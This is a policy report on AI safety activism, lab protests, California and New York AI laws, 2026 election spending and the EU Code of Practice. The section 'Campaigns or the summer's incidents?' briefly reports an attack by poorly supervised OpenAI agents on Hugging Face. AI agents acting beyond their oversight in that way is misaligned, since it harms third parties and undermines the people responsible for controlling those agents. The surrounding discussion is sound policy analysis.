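### Hunger strikes and blockades

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in early September 2025. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", according to The San Francisco Standard (2025), and he wanted Dario Amodei to explain in person why he wouldn't stop. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, where Denys Sheremet joined him.

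Trazzi soon stopped for health reasons. Transformer's weekly briefing *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* quotes him saying that his letter had reached Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Trazzi had asked Hassabis to commit publicly to halting frontier development if the other major labs agreed to do the same.

In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Stop The AI Race, a group that Trazzi now leads, points out that openness to a conditional pause was the main request of the 2025 protest. No other street campaign has come as close to getting a lab's leader to agree to its request. But Hassabis was answering an interviewer, and there is no evidence that he would have answered differently without the strike. In July the group was still demanding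 a formal public commitment from every major lab's chief executive.

If every lab promised to pause on the condition that all the others did, they could all stop or all carry on without breaking the promise, because it doesn't require anyone to stop first. Somebody would still have to do the hardest part, which is to set a date and check that labs in the United States and China complied. A chief executive therefore gives up little by agreeing, although a public promise might make it harder to refuse a real agreement later.

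On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI tried to disrupt OpenAI by chaining and locking the front door of its San Francisco offices and sitting in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports the conviction of one of them, aged 68, for these offences and unlawful assembly, with sentencing due in June 2026. OpenAI made no concession in response to the blockade.

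### Campaigning through Parliament

ControlAI, a London nonprofit, meets British parliamentarians one at a time and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By its own count, more than 100 had publicly done so by December 2025, but the government had not introduced such a law. Transformer reported that in September 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, answered a parliamentary question about the delay by promising that Britain would benefit from AI and that people would be protected.

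PauseAI also went to Parliament, but with a complaint about one company, Google. Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies that signed promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone but published nothing about its safety testing. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, because the release was "experimental". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew attention to the gap on 9 April. Google did not answer Nolan and Kahn's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

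Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, that did not mention outside testing. According to a PauseAI timeline, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name them. A longer report in late June did not name them either.

PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable for every release, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

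Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that the AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, which finally answered the question from April. But it acknowledged that it gave the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

Google may not have broken its word as clearly as the letter suggests. PauseAI accuses it of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, because Google said it had tested the model internally. The group's stronger complaint is that Google would not explain the government's role even when reporters asked. Google was also not the only lab to disclose little. Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said,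 the model was not a frontier model.

Google behaved differently with its next major model. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the AI Security Institute early access, and it named Apollo Research among the firms that had independently assessed the model. This met part of the letter's third request. The letter may have helped, but journalists had been criticising Google since April, and the company had promised the longer report in May, three months before the letter. California's SB 53, signed in September, would also soon require large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The campaign can most plausibly take credit for Google's answer about the institute, which came in response to the letter.

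PauseAI had asked for much less than a pause. Google could answer without delaying a product and would have found it awkward to dismiss a complaint based on its own written promise. The signatories could also vote on future AI laws, which gave Google more reason to reply to them than to a crowd outside its office.

### Do militant groups help moderate ones?

Even if OpenAI never responds to Stop AI's blockades, they might help other groups. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's militants on its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive if the militants make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look extreme.

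*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and office entrances, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and groups from the climate movement. Its radical group damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

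| Support for the moderate group | After a peaceful group | After a militant group |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, 7-point scale | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate, 100-point scale | 69.31 | 73.15 |

Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, militant tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

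The other group's tactics affected support for the moderate group more than its aims did. Support for the moderate group did not reliably change when the other group demanded an end to all use of animals instead of better conditions on farms. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI might look more reasonable because of Stop AI's blockades, but not because of Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. People who hear about a blockade one month and a lawful march the next may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble. The experiments also measured what people said they would support or do, not what they later did.

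A study of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, tested how a real disruptive campaign affected support for a more moderate group. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted traffic for a week by climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal article on the study in 2024. In Social Change Lab's earlier write-up, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by an estimated 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

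That link can explain only part of the increase. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, so if the estimate is in the survey's own units, the protest would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not significantly linked to support for climate policies, and the estimate was slightly negative. A campaign can therefore make a moderate organisation more popular without making its policies more likely to be adopted.

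Studies disagree about whether extreme protests damage the wider cause. Six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that such protests made people identify less with the causes behind them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, in which such tactics alienated people from the activists but did not measurably reduce support for climate action. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports that militants increased support for moderates in an experiment with 485 people and lost support themselves in another with 455.

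None of these studies was about AI, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect in AI protests. A militant group can make others look moderate only if many people have heard of it, and 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil after the M25 protests. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect is strongest in large movements where people can easily tell the factions apart. AI protest groups have names such as PauseAI, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Freeze AI Now, which a casual reader could confuse. Sprengholz, who studied Germany's Last Generation climate protesters, warns that militant action is a poor choice for an unpopular movement because it can provoke harsh government responses without bringing in new supporters.

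### Threats and disavowals

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The group said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. It said it had expelled him, warned the police and disavowed his actions.

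Quickly disavowing militants may help a moderate group as well as protect its reputation. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to benefit more when they distance themselves from militants, but they expect the benefit to shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. PauseAI has no part in Stop AI's blockades, but a critic who refers only to "AI protesters" can still blame PauseAI for them.

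Officials have also described peaceful disruption as dangerous. After the blockade trial, the San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's account of the evidence describes a chain, a padlock and people who refused to move, and mentions no injuries. Blocking a door can be hazardous in an emergency, but it is different from threatening to kill someone. Protest groups have a reason to make that distinction clear, and their opponents benefit if the public misses it.

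### Campaigns or the summer's incidents?

By late 2026, the labs' own leaders were talking about slowing down. Protesters had demanded this for years, but the Hugging Face attack had also just shown what badly supervised AI agents could do. Looking at the year's protests helps distinguish their influence from the attack's.

Crowds remained small. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people at his March demonstration and called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Financial Express puts the July march at about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*, which relies on the San Francisco Chronicle, puts it at a little over 200. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports the September turnout, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covers the two London marches. KQED's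 *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes the Bay Area part of a nationwide protest.

| Protest in 2026 | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | Over 300 |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Each lab should commit to pausing if the others do | Nearly 200 |
| San Francisco, 11 July | The same | Over 200 or about 400 |
| San Francisco, 17 September | The city should declare an emergency and enforce a pause | About two dozen |
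| Nationwide, October | A freeze on rapid AI development, and action by Congress | Not stated |
| London, November | A pause and tighter regulation | Hundreds |

The July march took place five days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have increased its turnout. The September rally came after the attack and was much smaller, but its organisers had called it at short notice for a Thursday morning. The two London marches may have been about the same size. These numbers don't suggest that the attack led many more people to protest, although the November marchers could cite its lessons.

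The protesters' demands changed more than turnout did. Until July they mostly wanted promises from chief executives, but in September and October they turned to governments. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* explains the September rally as a response to Amodei and Altman, whose calls for government intervention that week had gone unanswered in Washington. Trazzi wanted San Francisco to step in instead. In this case the labs' statements influenced the protesters rather than the reverse.

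The attack is a more likely cause of the labs' September promises than the protests. Three years of calls for a pause had not produced one, but within two months of OpenAI admitting that its agents were responsible for the attack, Amodei and Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators. The idea of a coordinated slowdown came before the attack, though. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said in January that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved. Campaigners may have helped keep the idea in circulation until the attack made it urgent, but it is equally possible that Amodei would have reached the same view without them.

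Polling can't settle the question yet. The Future of Life Institute's poll dates from October 2025, nine months before the attack, so it can show that the public already sympathized with campaigners but not whether the attack increased their support. Measuring the effect of a march or an incident would require surveying the same people before and after it, as Social Change Lab did for the M25 protests.

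## How do advocacy groups fare against industry in legislatures?

Advocacy groups helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, but both laws are weaker than the bills the groups first supported. Small groups have an opening in legislatures that they lack with labs, because they need only one sympathetic legislator to introduce a bill, and companies then have to argue about it in public. But companies can lobby the other legislators, pay for advertisements at the next election and ask the governor for a veto.

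### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. In California a bill's sponsor is usually an outside organisation that proposes it, helps write it and finds people to testify for it.

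SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, a new oversight board and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation.

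OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Many opponents argued that Congress should write such rules. They also worried about models with public weights, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. For example, Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

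The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of risk, so it would miss small models in dangerous uses and burden large ones in harmless uses. Cost is a crude measure of danger, but developers know roughly what a model will cost before they train it, and they can't yet predict its abilities that well. California could also have covered risky uses of small models in a separate law.

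Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. The group was co-led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on labs' claims. Wiener used much of this list, which now had the support of the governor's own advisers, in a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

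| Duty or company | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required, plus a report on each new frontier model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
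| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Included | Dropped |
| Annual outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's position | Qualified support after amendments | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead |
| Meta's position | Opposed | Called it a positive step |

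Most of the duties that remain require labs to disclose something, while the main ones that were dropped would have limited what labs could release or let outsiders check their work. OpenAI and Meta softened their positions, but the bill changed much more than their positions did. SB 53 largely requires what the leading labs had already promised to do, so it was easy for them to accept.

The law still matters because a lab can no longer quietly stop publishing its safety plans. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 1047's critics and supporters had discussed internal use much less than public releases. The $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter large developers by itself, since OpenAI took in that much about every 26 minutes at its 2025 rate of revenue.

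### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept the kind of release ban that California was dropping. The bill barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

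Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The version that takes effect in January 2027 has no release ban, and its maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million are 90% lower than in the original. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the original threshold was based on spending on computing. A well-funded lab with little revenue could therefore be exempt from those duties.

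Bores and Gounardes still kept some provisions that go further than California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

### How a group with a few staff can matter

Encode, which Fortune described in October 2025 as a three-person nonprofit, co-sponsored both California bills. Few state legislators employ anyone who knows how a frontier model works, so a group that brings them a workable draft decides where the negotiation starts. The group can also reuse that work in other states. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, as SB 53 does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill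 in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

Advocacy groups also find witnesses. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders published a letter disputing its reasons. A company has more trouble dismissing people who worked on its models than it does dismissing outsiders, whose predictions it can easily answer with different ones.

AI safety groups can make up for their lack of members by forming coalitions. Hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of audits of frontier models, but unions and parents' groups have members who vote and often already know their legislators. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047. In 2025, child-safety groups, musicians and Republican governors joined the opposition to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. AI safety groups could not have produced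 that margin by themselves. But coalition partners have their own priorities, and legislators may satisfy them with a law on chatbots for children that does nothing about frontier models.

Polls can reassure a nervous legislator. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup finding that 80% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A poll of Californians from the same autumn found that 77% wanted the government to make AI companies test their systems for safety and plan how to reduce harm. But results depend on how the question is worded. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, ran a poll with its own description of the bill and found more opponents than supporters. People may also favour a rule without caring enough for it to decide their vote.

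### What industry brings

Trade associations can work on far more bills than a small nonprofit can. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA's opposition to Connecticut's SB 5, a 2026 bill. CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

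CCIA's economists also give legislators an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue they expect from faster adoption of AI, so nearly the whole estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

Companies can also threaten to leave. OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. That is a good legal answer, but it would not reassure a governor worried about losing jobs and tax revenue.

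Executives can speak to legislators directly and commit their companies on the spot. In October 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was "in agreement" with her bill to give AI companies civil immunity in certain cases, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Advocates can tell a senator what terms a lab should accept, but they can't promise that the lab will accept them.

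### Election money in 2026

Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Brockman and his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta set up its own committees, partly to oppose state regulation.

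Public First supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. It raised $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and half of that came from Anthropic, so it is hardly a grassroots group. Two smaller committees, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates they regard as too close to the industry. Their backers include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

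| Network | Money received | Spending | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won |
| Meta's committees | $65 million, of which they refunded $25 million | $2.6 million through one committee in California legislative races | Three of the five Democrats that committee supported are new legislators |
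| Public First | $80 million, including $40 million from Anthropic | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Not stated | Not stated | All the candidates they opposed in the general election lost |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results for Leading the Future and Public First, but two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of its count. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) gives the figures for Meta's donations, which come from a New York Times report. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and gave no reason for them.

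Estimates of the total differ because trackers count different things. Gage uses federal records of spending for or against candidates and counts $72.3 million for AI-focused super PACs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Adding the two large networks' own claims gives about $117 million. On Gage's count, committees that favour regulation or oppose the industry outspent the other side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, but only because one frontier lab was paying for much of their campaign.

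The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. According to NDTV Profit, the industry side also lost a second donation of $25 million from Brockman, who cancelled it because OpenAI employees protested so strongly.

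In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage counts, including a Senate seat in South Carolina where its affiliates had backed Darline Graham. The Democrats Public First backed did well, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who supported AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Technology companies had more success in California's state elections. The *Los Angeles Times* article "After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol" (2026) reports that they and their investors spent at least $50 million, and that at least nine of the Democrats they supported won. California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, accounted for $17 million of that spending. The winners will vote on any successor to SB 53.

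### What the results can prove about money

A high win rate is weak evidence that a network's spending changed election results. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 wins even if its money changes no votes, and Leading the Future had 41. Backing likely winners is an old method. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calculates that 82% of the candidates endorsed by one cryptocurrency group in 2024 already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

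Losses also prove little. White found that crypto and AI committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. But $64 million of this was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total is a poor guide to AI spending. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In those conditions, Graham might have lost by more without the industry's help, or by less if her opponent could not have called her "Data Center Darline".

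The perfect record of the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together has the same problem, since almost all their targets were Republicans. Gage credits them with 11 defeats, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio appears on both groups' lists, so they opposed ten people.

Money probably has the most effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates. Ada Briceño, a labour leader running for California's Assembly, led Mark Pulido in her campaign's April polling. Interest groups, mainly Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, while outside supporters spent $500,000 for her. Pulido advanced and she did not. Her own poll is weak evidence that the spending changed the result, but the gap in spending was very large and came before she fell behind. A political scientist told the Los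 Angeles Times that early spending against the progressive Jackie Elward, in another Assembly district, had backfired by making her better known.

Running the advertisements only in randomly chosen districts would give better evidence. But donors may most want legislators who never face a hostile advertisement to vote as if they might, and neither this experiment nor election results could measure how often that happens. After November, however, members of Congress have at least as much reason to fear voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

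Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. But an industry trying to stop a law needs fewer legislators on its side than advocates trying to pass one. A federal bill generally needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so opponents have several chances to block or weaken it.

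### The dispute over federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, would give AI companies one set of rules instead of many. Their case for it is strongest where states make conflicting demands. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, cites laws that require a website to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. Advocates risk losing the state laws they have won if Congress preempts them and puts little in their place.

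In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety groups to move quickly to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier models, even if that meant abandoning their allies on other AI issues. Shakeel Hashim, who opposed the idea, summarised the argument in Transformer. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out frontier safety as more voters noticed AI. Industry super PACs were also preparing to spend, and he thought the safety groups' bargaining position would only get worse.

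Hashim replied that such a deal could not pass. Supporters of preemption had not found even 50 votes in the Senate, and each exception added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. He also thought the deal would vindicate critics who believed safety groups were secretly close to the industry, and that nobody would want to join a coalition with those groups again. If frontier safety really was about to lose public attention, the groups would need allies more than ever. He proposed a smaller trade, in which Congress would pass frontier safety rules and preempt state laws only on the same subjects.

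Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill that December, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported. President Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but it may still pressure states into weakening theirs. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

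The main effort in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June, when a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Fiefia objected to the length of the preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of the largest models and would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. The bill was close to the trade Hashim had proposed.

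The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

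So far Hashim's advice has held up. The safety groups kept their allies, the super PACs proved less frightening than Leicht expected, and the leading House bill now offers more and would require states to give up less. But Hashim could not have foreseen the Hugging Face attack or the size of the Democratic victory, and waiting had a drawback, since no federal frontier safety law was in force when the attack happened. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

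A federal floor would also be hard to apply. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents and California gives them 15 days, so a federal deadline of one week would override California's rule but not New York's. Comparing whole laws is harder, because a state might require stricter audits than Congress but set lower fines. If courts had to decide each time which law was more protective, companies could still face the mix of state rules they had hoped to escape.

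## How do regulators use outside experts, and how do labs influence regulators?

Once a law on AI safety takes effect, officials have to judge whether labs are following it, and few governments can do that alone. Officials depend on labs for access to unreleased models and internal records. They also need people who know how to test a model, most of whom work at labs, universities or small nonprofits. Outside experts need governments too, because a report by METR or Apollo Research has no legal force unless an official acts on it. Labs need regulators and outside experts less, but they try to stay on good terms with both because a regulator can fine them and a respected outsider can vouch for them.

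### The British and American institutes

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading labs agreed that governments could test their new models before release, but the agreement was not binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the labs had still not given the institute early access. Access improved later, though not always by much. Despite its government backing, the institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Apollo Research, a small nonprofit, according to Charnock and colleagues.

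The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025 but kept it as the companies' main contact for testing. Labs also benefit from cooperating, because governments have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that lets their staff run tests no private evaluator could. A lab that cooperates can also argue that governments don't need to force it to.

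Both institutes hired people from the labs and from the nonprofits around them. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led governance work at OpenAI. In 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. People also move from the institutes to the labs. Jasmine Wang, for example, left the British institute for OpenAI.

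*Law Proofing the Future* cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's point that agencies often rely on hires from industry, which can bias regulation. A former lab researcher may sympathise with old colleagues or hope to work with them again. But they also know which records a lab keeps and when an answer is evasive. A government that refused to hire such people would have to believe more of what labs told it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. That would work better in accountancy, which has many qualified people, than in a field of a few dozen organisations.

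Governments also pay outsiders for work they can't do themselves, as the European AI Office does with METR. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. An academic who refuses direct funding from Anthropic could therefore receive some of the company's money through a government grant. A public body runs the fund, which puts some distance between the donor and the researcher, but Anthropic can stop contributing.

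### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission asked 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others signed up to take part, and they commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

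Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured the companies. In their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, they objected that model developers could attend special workshops with the experts leading the work. Most other participants could only submit written comments and join crowded online meetings. The groups argued that large technology companies had used their position to weaken the rules.

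The Commission said it held the workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to developers, so the drafters needed to hear from them in each round. It also said it would make minutes available to everyone taking part. The Act partly supports this approach, since it lets the AI Office invite all model developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups and independent experts "may support the process". Some of the inequality the campaigners objected to was therefore already in the law. Minutes are also a poor substitute for attending, because a civil society group that reads a company's claim afterwards cannot question it while the drafters are listening.

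Companies' special access to the drafting doesn't prove that they had special influence over it. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks they might consider, a change that critics of the drafting disliked. The final text requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A shorter list suits companies, but it also suits the AI safety groups that worry most about those dangers. Industry pressure is therefore only one possible explanation for the change, and civil society was divided. The outcome didn't please every company either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

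The final text gives outside evaluators a firmer role than the Act does. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A lab can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the lab searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce, especially if a lab offers terms that a good evaluator would reject.

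After release, signatories must also give some evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators the lab has accepted, not everyone with an account.

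The main weakness is that the Code is vague about how much access labs should give. Charnock and colleagues point out that it asks for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something "more innovative". They match these phrases to their three levels of access, from querying a model to studying its internals, but that is their own interpretation. A lab can offer the lowest level and call it best practice, and the AI Office would then have to explain why that was not enough.

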